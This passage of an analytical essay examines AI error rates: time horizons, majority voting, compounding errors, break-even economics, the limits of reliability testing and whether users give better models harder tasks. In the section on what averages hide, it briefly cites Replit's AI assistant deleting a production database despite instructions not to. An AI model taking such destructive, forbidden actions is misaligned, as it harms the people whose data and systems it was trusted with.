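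Tasks in METR's data differ in this way. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Zhao proves that when the ratio is below 0.25, as it is for all six newer models, the curve is compatible with a risk per minute that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Running the same task repeatedly provides more information, but only if the early part of a long task is as easy as a short task, and that assumption failed in Zhao's experiments.

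The choice of curve makes a large difference at high success rates. For Claude Mythos Preview, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about 15 minutes, while METR's curve, extended to 99%, gives between 3 and 4 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons. If so, requiring 99% success delays the automation of a given task but doesn't rule it out. Metavert gives the current doubling time as about 129 days. At that pace, the 99% horizon would reach any given length a little over two years after the 50% horizon on the half-life model, or nearly three years after it on METR's curve for Mythos Preview. Both figures assume that the trend continues and that the curves hold far outside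 the tested range.

### Voting on every step

METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. When work divides into pieces like this, an operator can also correct errors in each piece separately by asking the model several times and taking the majority answer.

Suppose a model has an error rate of 1%, and three independent attempts vote on each step. The majority is wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong. In the worst case, where wrong attempts always agree, the probability is

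3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 97%, but this scheme would still make about 300 mistakes over a million steps.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a stricter vote in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time, working alone, could seldom solve the puzzle with more than five or six disks.

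MAKER made a separate request to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, for each move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and nothing else. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position. MAKER kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position on to the next request. If e is the error rate of a single answer and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, then

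P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + (e / (1 − e))^k)

The model's error rate was around 1 in 1,000. With no voting, the chance of a million correct moves would be about 1 in 10^456. Here is the chance of getting the whole puzzle right with different leads:

| Error rate of a single answer | Lead of 2 votes | Lead of 3 votes | Lead of 4 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | Practically zero | 34% | 99% |

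Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes for each move, and MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This took at least three requests per move. The number of requests per move rises slowly with task length, because the necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The experiment shows that a residual error rate does not rule out every long task. The researchers admit that a short conventional program would solve the same puzzle. They gave the model a plan to test whether it could carry the plan out over a very long task.

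Few tasks divide into steps as easily as this puzzle. Each move depends only on the current position, which fits in a short prompt, and two correct answers are identical, so software can count the votes. When a request covers several moves, the answers match less often, and the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per request. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Nobody can list those steps in advance or summarise the current state in a few lines. Sinha and colleagues found that voting on the final answer to a long calculation barely increased the length of calculation that models could handle.

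Voting also can't correct errors that recur on every attempt, as most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors did in Humanity's First Exam. If a model always gives the same wrong answer at one step in 100,000, a puzzle of a million moves contains about ten such steps, and the chance of solving it is below 1 in 10,000 however large a lead in votes the system requires.

Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors before the main run. They tested the model twice on 10,000 of the moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. But at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, each pass contained only about ten mistakes, so the check could have missed a modest overlap. Some overlap did appear in the full run, where one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Very long or badly formatted replies were more likely to be wrong, and to be wrong on the same moves. MAKER discarded such replies and asked again, which reduced the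 overlap.

### When length makes an error rate intolerable

The length of a task matters when a mistake carries over into later steps. Suppose a model enters 500 invoices and gets 1% of them wrong. If the invoices are independent, about five will be wrong, and the share would be the same for 50 or 5,000. If instead each entry updates a running balance, one mistake makes the final balance wrong. The chance that the balance is right is then 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so a model that is tolerable for entering separate invoices is useless for this job.

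For a 95% chance of a correct balance, the model would need an error rate of about 1 in 10,000, which people seldom beat even on the simplest industrial tasks. Bookkeepers catch errors by comparing their balance with the bank's at regular intervals. A model that errs once in every hundred entries gets a batch of 20 right on the first attempt 82% of the time. If the firm checks the balance after each batch and has the model redo any that don't match, the model does each batch 1.22 times on average, so the firm gets a correct balance for 22% more work. This works only if the check catches every mistake and the model does not repeat the same one on each attempt.

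An agent that spends the equivalent of 12 human hours redesigning a firm's software may have no independent record to check its work against until the end. A wrong decision in the first hour then affects everything that follows, and repairing it can cost more than the agent saved. As the number of consequential decisions in such work grows, the error rate per step has to fall roughly in proportion, or people have to find intermediate results they can check.

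## When an error rate is low enough for a use

A bookkeeping firm that has to redo a fifth of its batches still benefits from using a model that saves it enough time. A similar calculation for a single output gives the highest error rate at which a model is worth using.

### The break-even rule

Let g be the gain from a right output, compared with doing the job without the model, and let L be the net loss from a wrong output that nobody notices. With an error rate of e, the average result per output is (1 − e)g − eL, which is above zero when

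e < g / (g + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. Here it is for three uses, with invented figures:

| Use | Gain from a right output | Loss from an unnoticed wrong one | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft email | $2 | $10 | 16.7% |
| Customer-support answer | $5 | $100 | 4.8% |
| Drug dose | $2 | $20,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

The loss for a drug dose averages many harmless mistakes and a few grave ones. None of the three rates is zero, which supports the objection to premise 2 that no use demands perfection. But the tolerable error rate for the email is more than 1,600 times the rate for the dose.

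With the same figures, a model whose error rate is one percentage point lower is worth (g + L)/100 more per output, which is 12 cents for an email, $1.05 for a support answer and about $200 for a dose. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, compared models in this way on difficult mathematics questions and found that reasoning models were the better buy once a mistake cost more than one cent. They advise firms that automate meaningful work to use the most powerful model available, because errors will probably cost far more than the model does.

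An operator can also apply the rule to each output separately, if the model's confidence shows which outputs are likely to be wrong. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) tested software that routes support tickets to teams. A right decision carried no penalty, handing the ticket to a person carried a penalty of 1, and a wrong decision carried a penalty of 5. Compared with handing the ticket over, a right decision gained 1 and a wrong one lost 4, so the break-even error rate was 20%.

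The researchers adjusted the language models' confidence scores to match their actual accuracy. In seven of the eight set-ups, none of the 1,000 test tickets reached 80% confidence after this adjustment, so a person had to handle them all. The eighth, which used Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, routed 19 tickets, all correctly. A much older technique, which weighs the words in each ticket, routed 49% of the tickets with 98% accuracy and cut the average cost from 1 to 0.56. Lowering its threshold to 60% reduced the cost further, to 0.47, because it routed about 88% of the additional tickets correctly. The break-even rule applies to the actual error rate, which stated confidence can predict poorly.

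### When checking pays

Now suppose that a person checks every output at a cost of c and catches a share d of the errors. When she catches one, she discards the output and does the job by hand, so the error costs her only the check. The average result becomes (1 − e)g − e(1 − d)L − c, and the model is worth using when

e < (g − c) / (g + (1 − d)L)

| Use | Cost of a check | Share of errors caught | Break-even rate without checks | Break-even rate with checks |
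|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft email | $0.50 | 90% | 16.7% | 50% |
| Customer-support answer | $1 | 90% | 4.8% | 26.7% |
| Drug dose | $1 | 95% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

In all three cases, checking makes it possible to use a model with a much higher error rate. A check saves an average of e × d × L, so it is worth its cost only if e is above c/(dL). For support answers, that threshold is 1.1%. The firm should check a model whose error rate is between 1.1% and 26.7%, use one with a lower rate unchecked, and not use one with a higher rate.

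Checking cancels the gain when c is as large as g. If a pharmacist has to work out the dose herself to check it, the check costs $2 and even a perfect model saves nothing, though the model might still be useful as a second opinion on her calculation. A careless check doesn't help much either. If the pharmacist caught only half the errors, the break-even rate for doses would be 1 in 10,000, the same as with no check.

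### Sorting uses by their costs

The consultant John D. Cook (2025), in *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, sorts uses of AI by two of these quantities, the cost of an error and the cost of checking. Here is an example of each combination:

| | Checking is cheap | Checking is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Errors cost little | A picture for a slide | A summary of a long report, for background reading |
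| Errors cost a lot | Business software, for a programmer who could have written it | Safety-critical software, for someone who cannot program |

Cook advises against using AI where errors are harmful and hard to check for, unless the user can reduce the harm or find an easier way to check. He also notes that AI errors look plausible, which makes checking harder. For example, a model that gets the capital of Illinois wrong might say Chicago but wouldn't say Seattle.

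The sorting is only a rough guide because it leaves out the gain and the error rate. A $1 check is cheap if the answer saves $5 but too expensive if it saves 80 cents. A use in the bottom right corner can still be worthwhile if the model's error rate is low enough.

In *Are better models better?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) separates tasks with better and worse answers, such as writing advertising copy, from tasks whose answers are only right or wrong. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o how many people worked as elevator operators in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982, but the model got it wrong even when he gave it the census document and explained where to look. His main complaint was that he couldn't tell whether an answer was right without looking it up, so checking took as much work as doing the job himself. He concluded that he could not use a language model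 for such questions at all.

GPT-4o is long out of date, and Evans's conclusion was too strong even then. Each answer is either right or wrong, but a model's error rate can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If a wrong count did Evans ten times as much harm as a right one did him good, he could use an unchecked model that was wrong less than one time in 11. He partly concedes this when he says that models might converge on being right 99.99% of the time, in which case it might not matter whether they understand anything. His distinction still explains why small improvements help more with some tasks, since slightly better copy is worth slightly more, while a count that is slightly less wrong is usually still useless.

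### How the standard changes the success rate

When answers vary in quality, the error rate depends on how good they have to be. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) measured this effect in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. From the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations, they chose 6,648 tasks that involve text and that a language model could plausibly help workers do faster. Workers with experience of the job then rated answers from 41 models on a scale from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would judge them. A score of 7 or more meant that the manager could use the answer without edits.

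| Standard | Answers that met it | Largest loss at which unchecked use pays |
|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 60.0% | 1.5 times the gain |
| At least as good as an average worker's (8 or more) | 49.7% | 0.99 times the gain |
| Better than an average worker's (9) | 27.0% | 0.37 times the gain |

The last column applies the break-even rule, which allows unchecked use only if L/g is below (1 − e)/e. The same answers have an error rate of 40% or 73%, depending on the standard.

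These averages include many older and smaller models. In April 2026, Fortune reported from the first version of the study that the models of late 2025 had a success rate of about 65% at the lowest standard. The best models of that period scored above 70% on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, according to the revised version of July. Success also varied by occupation, from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. Making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, a much smaller decline than in METR's software tests. However, every prompt contained all the necessary information and answers were limited to 700 words, so the study left out much of what makes long jobs hard.

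If progress continues at its recent pace, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97% by 2030 at the lowest standard and 78 to 91% at the highest. They regard these figures as an upper bound. Even at 97%, unchecked use is worthwhile only if the harm from a mistake is less than about 32 times the benefit of a success, and in the example the harm from a wrong dose is 10,000 times the benefit. A firm can do better than the average by picking the tasks that models do best. But the ratings reflect what experienced workers would accept, so an invented reference could count as a success if the rater missed it.

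### What averages hide

Almost all of the expected loss can come from errors too rare to show up in a trial. Suppose that of every 1,000 wrong support answers, 999 cost the firm $10 each and one leads to a lawsuit that costs $90,010. The average loss is $100, as in the first table, but 90% of it comes from a single answer. If the firm tries the model on 5,000 customers and it is wrong 2% of the time, there will be about 100 wrong answers and a 90% chance that none of them leads to a lawsuit. If none does, the firm will estimate L at $10 and the break-even rate at 33%, although the true break-even rate is 4.8%.

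Rabanser and colleagues report the severity of failures separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. One of their examples of a serious failure comes from the software company Replit, whose AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

The break-even rule also adds up gains and losses as if they all fell on the same people. Suppose customers bear $80 of the $100 average loss from a wrong support answer. The firm then loses only $20, and its break-even rate is 20%. At error rates between 4.8% and 20%, the model makes money for the firm but does more harm than good overall, unless law or custom makes the firm pay for the customers' losses.

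A low error rate can still mean many errors. McDonald's serves about 70 million people a day, so an ordering system that insulted one customer in a million would insult 70 a day. alyssavance, who worked on AI for the chain's drive-throughs, guesses in *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022) that McDonald's staff do something comparable about once per 2.5 billion customers, based on the number of news reports. The drive-through system avoided the risk by speaking only lines that people had approved in advance.

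Scale alone doesn't change the break-even rate, because it multiplies gains as well as losses. But it matters when losses grow faster than the number of errors. For example, 70 insults a day could ruin a brand, even though one insult leads only to a complaint.

### Targets in safety engineering

Aircraft engineers set stricter targets for more harmful failures. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on assessing aircraft systems, classifies failures from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The target for catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. Roughly 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft, so each is allowed a hundredth of that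 rate.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, show that a limit of one in a billion is reasonable, though it sounds impossibly strict. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of experiencing a given catastrophic failure at least once. If all 100 kinds of catastrophic failure occurred at the permitted rate, the fleet would have about ten such accidents over that period.

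A failure rate per hour has to be converted before it can be compared with an error rate per answer. A flight computer may process ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure on that flight below one in a billion, it can fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10^15. No language model comes near this rate, though few people would want to use one for flight control.

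The requirement that Littlewood and Strigini quoted for airliners did not cover software faults. Certifiers judged software largely by whether its developers had followed recommended practices. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still consider this approach inadequate because good practice does not guarantee an extremely reliable product.

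### How low a rate testing can prove

If a model's true error rate is p, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a model passes all n trials, we can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons, who might otherwise think an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

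For the dose model, which needs an error rate below 1 in 10,000, that again means some 30,000 trials without a mistake. If the model made one mistake, the hospital would need about 47,000 trials for the same conclusion. Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it also applies to subgroups of patients. If only 300 of the hospital's 30,000 trials were doses for newborn babies, and the model made no mistakes, the trials would only support an error rate below 1 in 100 for newborns.

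With the break-even rule, this means that n clean trials can justify unchecked use only if the harm from a mistake is less than about n/3 times the gain. The 95% confidence level is a choice, though. Someone who starts with no idea of the error rate and then sees n clean trials can reasonably estimate it at 1/(n + 2), and a hospital willing to act on that estimate would need only about 10,000 trials.

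Even 30,000 trials without an error give limited assurance. Littlewood and Strigini prove that if a system has run for some time without failing, and we know nothing else about it, there is a 50% chance that it will fail over the next period of the same length. A hospital that sets 200 doses a day would take 150 days to reach 30,000. If all of them were right, it should still expect a 50% chance of a wrong dose in the next 150 days.

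The trials must also resemble real use, and their results apply only to the version tested. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) notes that even a repaired program may need fresh evidence of how often it fails. Testing and repairing also bring diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In one military-style command system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

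Direct testing would take too long to confirm the low failure rates required of aircraft software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed to fail on one ten-hour flight in a billion. At that rate, testers would have to run one copy for 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. Testing takes much less time if the system receives few inputs in use and can process them quickly in a test. With one input a day in use and a tenth of a second per test, one copy would need 1.3 years.

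Many language-model jobs are like this, since a hospital can run thousands of test questions overnight. But, as Butler and Finelli point out, the testers also have to decide whether each answer is right. If that takes a pharmacist five minutes, checking 30,000 answers takes 2,500 hours. The pharmacist must also be extremely accurate. If she wrongly passes one bad answer in five, a model that gives 1.25 wrong doses in 10,000 will appear to give only one. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point in 2011 that cheap computing has made huge tests feasible, so doubts about the test itself have become more important.

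Other evidence helps, but not enough to reach the strictest targets. Littlewood and Strigini considered the developer's record, mathematical proofs about the design, and several versions of a program written by separate teams. Such versions still tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so multiplying their failure rates doesn't give the chance that they all fail together. Littlewood and Strigini later said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can prove, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

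No use requires an error rate of zero, but some require a rate so low that nobody can show in advance that a model meets it. This makes premise 2 stronger than the break-even rule alone suggests. Littlewood and Strigini, writing about critical software in general, said that society can respond to this problem by keeping the software out of service, deploying it with limited confidence, or openly accepting a less strict target.

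### People as the standard

The dose example assumed that the pharmacist never makes a mistake. If her error rate is h, her work costs w per dose and a wrong dose does harm H whoever sets it, replacing her pays when the model's error rate is below

h + w/H

With h at 1 in 1,000, w at $2 and H at about $20,000, the model's error rate can be as high as 1.1 in 1,000, which is 11 times the previous limit. About 2,700 trials without an error would be enough to show that the model meets the new limit. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients, because human surgeons fail fairly often.

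At some tasks, however, people are extremely reliable. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. alyssavance calculates that if a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, only one decision in 10 billion ends in a death. A similar estimate for airline pilots is one fatal error per billion opportunities.

Readers of the essay objected that drivers make many more mistakes than these figures count, but can usually correct them with their next decision. Others pointed out that engineers have spent decades designing roads, cars and surgical procedures around human error. They are right that the figures measure uncorrected disasters and shouldn't be compared with a model's share of wrong answers. But safeguards designed for human mistakes may not catch a model's, so a fair comparison would test the model in the actual job and count the same kind of harm.

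A comparison with human error rates should use the people the model would replace. One reader noted that robot taxis would mostly replace taxi drivers, who are more likely to be sober than the average driver in the accident statistics. In a hospital with no pharmacist on duty at night, the right comparison may be a tired junior doctor.

People's errors also vary more from case to case than a model's do. Suppose a group of hospitals sets 100,000 doses a day. If many pharmacists each make independent mistakes on 1 dose in 1,000, there will be around 100 wrong doses a day, scattered over different drugs and patients. A single model that is always wrong about a drug that makes up 1 dose in 1,000 also produces about 100 wrong doses a day, but they all go to patients taking that drug. Someone may spot this pattern sooner, and one correction will fix it in every hospital. But if an epidemic makes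 the drug common, thousands of patients could get the wrong dose before anyone notices. Hospitals that replace many pharmacists with one model therefore need either a lower average error rate than the pharmacists had or a quick way to detect a repeated mistake.

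## Whether deployment moves models into harder tasks

Premise 3 is that errors persist because people give better models harder work. For example, a hospital might let a model that sets doses choose the drugs as well. Evidence for or against this premise has to come from how people use models.

### The Peter Principle

According to the Peter Principle, organisations promote people who do their jobs well until they reach a job they do badly, and then leave them there. If the same happens with language models, people will use each new model on work slightly too hard for it, so models will keep looking incompetent even as they improve.

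*The LLM Peter Principle*, a post on the blog Perhaps worth considering, gives the programming tool Cursor as an example. In mid-2024, Cursor had a Composer mode, in which the user chose the relevant files and the model edited them. This worked well, so Cursor added an Agent mode, in which the model also searched for files and ran commands. This gave the model more decisions to make, and so more chances to make a bad one.

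Critics object that the Peter principle depends on features of human careers that models lack. A promoted clerk leaves the old job, but a firm can run one copy of a model in the old job and another in the new one. Firms promote people partly to reward them, a motive that doesn't apply to models. Managers also hate demoting a respected colleague, but ending a model's trial hurts no one's feelings. On this view, firms will treat harder tasks as experiments and stop the ones that fail.

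Defenders of the principle reply that it doesn't depend on promotion. Once someone makes money from agents in one line of work, other people will try similar agents in similar work that is probably a little harder. To stop using a model, a firm that has dismissed its staff would have to rehire them and admit a mistake, so its managers may prefer to keep the model and work around its faults. A model that does a job badly may also still be worth keeping if its error rate is below the break-even rate.

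The first part of this reply explains why tasks get harder, but not why errors stay common, since firms could wait until a model is good enough before expanding its use. The point about rehiring may apply to fewer firms than it seems. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. A firm that only hired fewer people has no former employees to win back. But interviewees also said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI, and undoing that is expensive too. Since all 58 companies use Claude, the interviews can't show how many others tried a model and gave up.

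Cursor's history also weakens the objection that a model can always keep its old job, because a customer can't return a model to that job once the vendor stops offering it as a product. The blogger went back to Composer whenever agents proved unreliable, until Cursor disabled it. But the blogger also reports that coding agents have since become very good in their wider role, and that vendors responded by encouraging users to put agents in charge of swarms of other agents. Unlike a clerk promoted too far, who stays bad at the new job, a model may have a successor that becomes good at it, so errors might rise with each expansion and fall again before the next.

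### A model of the moving margin

A small calculation shows what it would take for errors to persist. Suppose that a model's error rate on a task of length d is

1 − e^(−d/s)

where s is the model's strength. This is the half-life model in different units, with s equal to about 1.44 times the 50% time horizon. Firms use the model on every task where its error rate is below 10%, so the longest task they give it has length

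d = −s × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105s

If tasks of every length up to that limit are equally common, the average error rate is 1 − 0.1/0.10536, or about 5.1%. Here is what happens when the model's strength quadruples:

| | s = 10 hours | s = 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task firms give the model | 63 minutes | 4 hours 13 minutes |
| Error rate on the longest task | 10% | 10% |
| Average error rate over all tasks | 5.1% | 5.1% |
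| Error rate on a 63-minute task | 10% | 2.6% |

The average alone doesn't show that the model has improved. A firm that kept to its old tasks would see its average error rate fall from 5.1% to 1.3%. Even the firms that expanded are better off, because their tasks are now four times as long on average, so they have a quarter as many failures per hour of work completed.

The constant average error rate depends on strong assumptions: firms never change their 10% limit, know the model's true error rate, and always have longer tasks waiting that are as common as the short ones. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results. Each row below starts from a longest task of 63 minutes and an average error rate of 5.1%.

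| What else changes as s rises from 10 to 40 hours | Longest task | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 hours 13 minutes | 5.1% |
| Mistakes cost more on longer tasks | 2 hours 8 minutes | 2.6% |
| No useful task takes more than 2 hours | 2 hours | 2.5% |
| The newly added tasks make up only a tenth of use | 4 hours 13 minutes | 1.8% |
| Buyers begin to think the model twice as strong as it is | 8 hours 26 minutes | 9.8% |
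| Competition leads firms to accept a 20% error rate | 8 hours 56 minutes | 10.4% |

A 10% limit is the break-even error rate when the loss from a mistake is nine times the gain from a success. The second row assumes that this ratio is nine for a 63-minute task and grows in proportion to task length. Firms then expand into longer tasks more cautiously, and the error rate roughly halves. But the expected loss on an average task stays at about 0.3 times the gain, because each mistake on the longer tasks does more harm.

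If useful tasks run out, further progress can only make the existing ones safer. At a strength of 400 hours, the average error rate in the third row would be 0.25%. The result is similar if most people keep asking for the same short jobs while a minority try much longer ones, as in the fourth row.

Buyers who can't see the error rate may guess too high or too low, but these mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose half of firms think the model is twice as strong as it is, and half think it is only half as strong. The overconfident firms then use it on four times as wide a range of tasks as the cautious firms, so they account for four-fifths of all tasks. The average error rate is 8.4%, compared with 5.1% if every firm judged correctly. It stays at 8.4% as models improve, unless buyers become better or worse at judging them. Overconfidence is probably the more common mistake among firms that rely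 on tests, because real customers do odd things that testers didn't anticipate.

Competition can also raise the error rate. A firm that fears losing a market may launch with a 20% error rate and hope that the next version will fix the problem. This raises the average once, to 10.4%, and it would keep rising only if firms kept relaxing their limits. Quick checks also raise the average, but for a better reason, since a programmer who can quickly spot and discard a failed attempt may accept failure half the time. With a limit of 50%, the average error rate is 28%.

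### Harder tasks and higher success rates

Anthropic has published the most detailed data on these questions, using its Claude models to classify large samples of customer sessions by difficulty, autonomy and success.

Programmers have been giving the models harder work. According to a summary of *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, the average complexity of tasks among Anthropic's staff rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale between February and August 2025. The longest chain of actions Claude took without human input grew from 9.8 to 21.2, and the share of work spent building new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%.

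The same thing happened among customers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. The researchers estimated what each job would have cost on a freelance marketplace. The average value rose by 27%, and by about 43% for sessions that built something new.

But success rates rose, whereas they would have stayed flat if firms had behaved as the simple calculation assumes. Among sessions that produced code, the share with a verified success (meaning hard evidence such as passing tests) increased over those seven months, both for software professionals and for everyone else. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that among the company's staff, Claude Code's success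 rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

These figures are evidence against a constant error rate, but they aren't conclusive. A more valuable job may be longer without being harder, and the freelance prices are rough estimates. Claude judged success from the transcripts, and nobody checked whether the code kept working afterwards. The success rate also depends heavily on how success is defined. Of the code-producing sessions run by software professionals, 89% were at least partly successful, but only 34% were verified successes. Some of the increase could come from users running more tests, which would make success easier to verify but not more likely.

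Data from November 2025 confirm that models fail more often on longer tasks, but their success rate falls surprisingly slowly as tasks get longer. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) examined requests sent through the interface firms use to build Claude into their own software. Claude succeeded on about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and about 45% of tasks that would take five hours or more. If success fell exponentially with length, a 60% rate on half-hour tasks would imply a rate below 1% on five-hour tasks.

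This is partly because people choose which tasks to give the model. They avoid long jobs that they expect it to fail, so success rates in use overstate what the model could do on all jobs of that length. Appel and colleagues add that a better model might show no improvement on this measure, because users may respond by bringing harder versions of the same kind of task. That would be a small example of premise 3, but they suggest it only as a possibility. The 60% and 45% are also poor estimates of how often deployed systems fail, because each record was a single request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer job.

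### When new users bring easier tasks

The average task can get easier even if every user moves to harder tasks, because new users start with simple ones. In *Learning curves*, the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared conversations on the Claude website in November 2025 and February 2026. The education needed to understand the average prompt fell from 12.2 years to 11.9, and the average wage for the kind of work involved fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90. New users were asking about sports results and the weather, while programmers were moving to other Anthropic products.

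The education level of users' prompts was almost one year higher for each additional year since they had signed up. People who had joined at least six months earlier also had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than the rest, and the gap was about 3 points among people doing the same task. People may learn where the model is reliable and how to ask for what they want. But the sample contains only people who were still using Claude, so those who got poor results may have already left.

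Premise 3 therefore fits experienced users better than users as a whole. The error rate of a general assistant sold to millions of people may fall mainly because most of them ask for easy things, such as recipes, even while a few customers give the same model tasks at the limit of its ability.

### Whether people use models beyond their competence

Harder tasks make errors persist only if people expand their use of models at least as fast as the models improve. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy argues that, if anything, people expand it more slowly. The study measured the length of turns in Claude Code, from when Claude starts work to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then declined somewhat. Most of the growth in autonomy therefore came from a tiny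 share of use, much as in the fourth row of the table.

This growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, typical use is well within what models can do reliably, which is the opposite of what the Peter Principle predicts.

The comparison between the length of these turns and METR's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 is weak evidence for this. A firm that would tolerate only a 10% error rate would have to limit the model to tasks shorter than even its 80% horizon of 49 minutes, and, as Anthropic acknowledges, a time horizon is not the time a model spends running. The smooth growth is better evidence, but it would also appear if users kept extending a model's work a little at a time until it failed.

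People can also make a task harder without changing what they ask for, by leaving more of it to the model. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in ordinary conversations, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same tasks. The median conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. This difference would not show up in a survey that recorded both as "writing a blog post".

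The harm mistakes can do seems to have limited expansion so far. In the autonomy study's sample of almost a million actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where programmers can usually undo a bad change. Anthropic expects agents to spread into fields where more is at stake. If firms become more cautious as this happens, error rates should fall, as in the second row of the table. A company that launches early in such a field to beat its rivals would push error rates up.

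### More mistakes at the same error rate

The number of mistakes can grow quickly even if the error rate stays the same, because people use models more. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that the number of code changes per engineer was 5.1 times its December 2025 level, and that engineers deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code written by people.

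Suppose that engineers reverse 2% of changes. A team that used to make 1,000 changes a month reversed 20 of them. At 5,100 changes it reverses 102, and a manager who sees five times as many reversals could easily conclude that the agents are getting worse. (Reversals are an imperfect measure of quality, because nobody reverses a fault that nobody has noticed.)

The same arithmetic applies to reports of AI incidents. If people use models ten times as much and the error rate halves, the number of incidents still grows fivefold. A count of incidents can show that harm is growing, which may be reason enough to act, but it can't support premise 3 unless somebody also counts how often people used models for the same kind of work.

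Failed experiments also attract attention. A shop that lets a model negotiate refunds for a week and then withdraws it may get more news coverage than a thousand shops whose models answer questions about opening hours. Models could therefore still look incompetent even if firms always withdrew failing ones promptly, as critics of the Peter Principle expect them to. Usage records have the opposite bias, because abandoned deployments produce no more sessions to measure.

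### Which version of the premise survives

There is good evidence that people give better models harder tasks in programming, and some evidence that experienced users do so in general. The stronger claim, that they do so fast enough to keep the overall error rate constant, is still a conjecture, and Anthropic's data on coding are evidence against it. Those data come from one company, whose own model did much of the grading, and they provide little evidence about customer service, medicine or law. A better test would follow the same firms through several model upgrades, record the type, length and outcome of every task, and include the deployments they withdrew.

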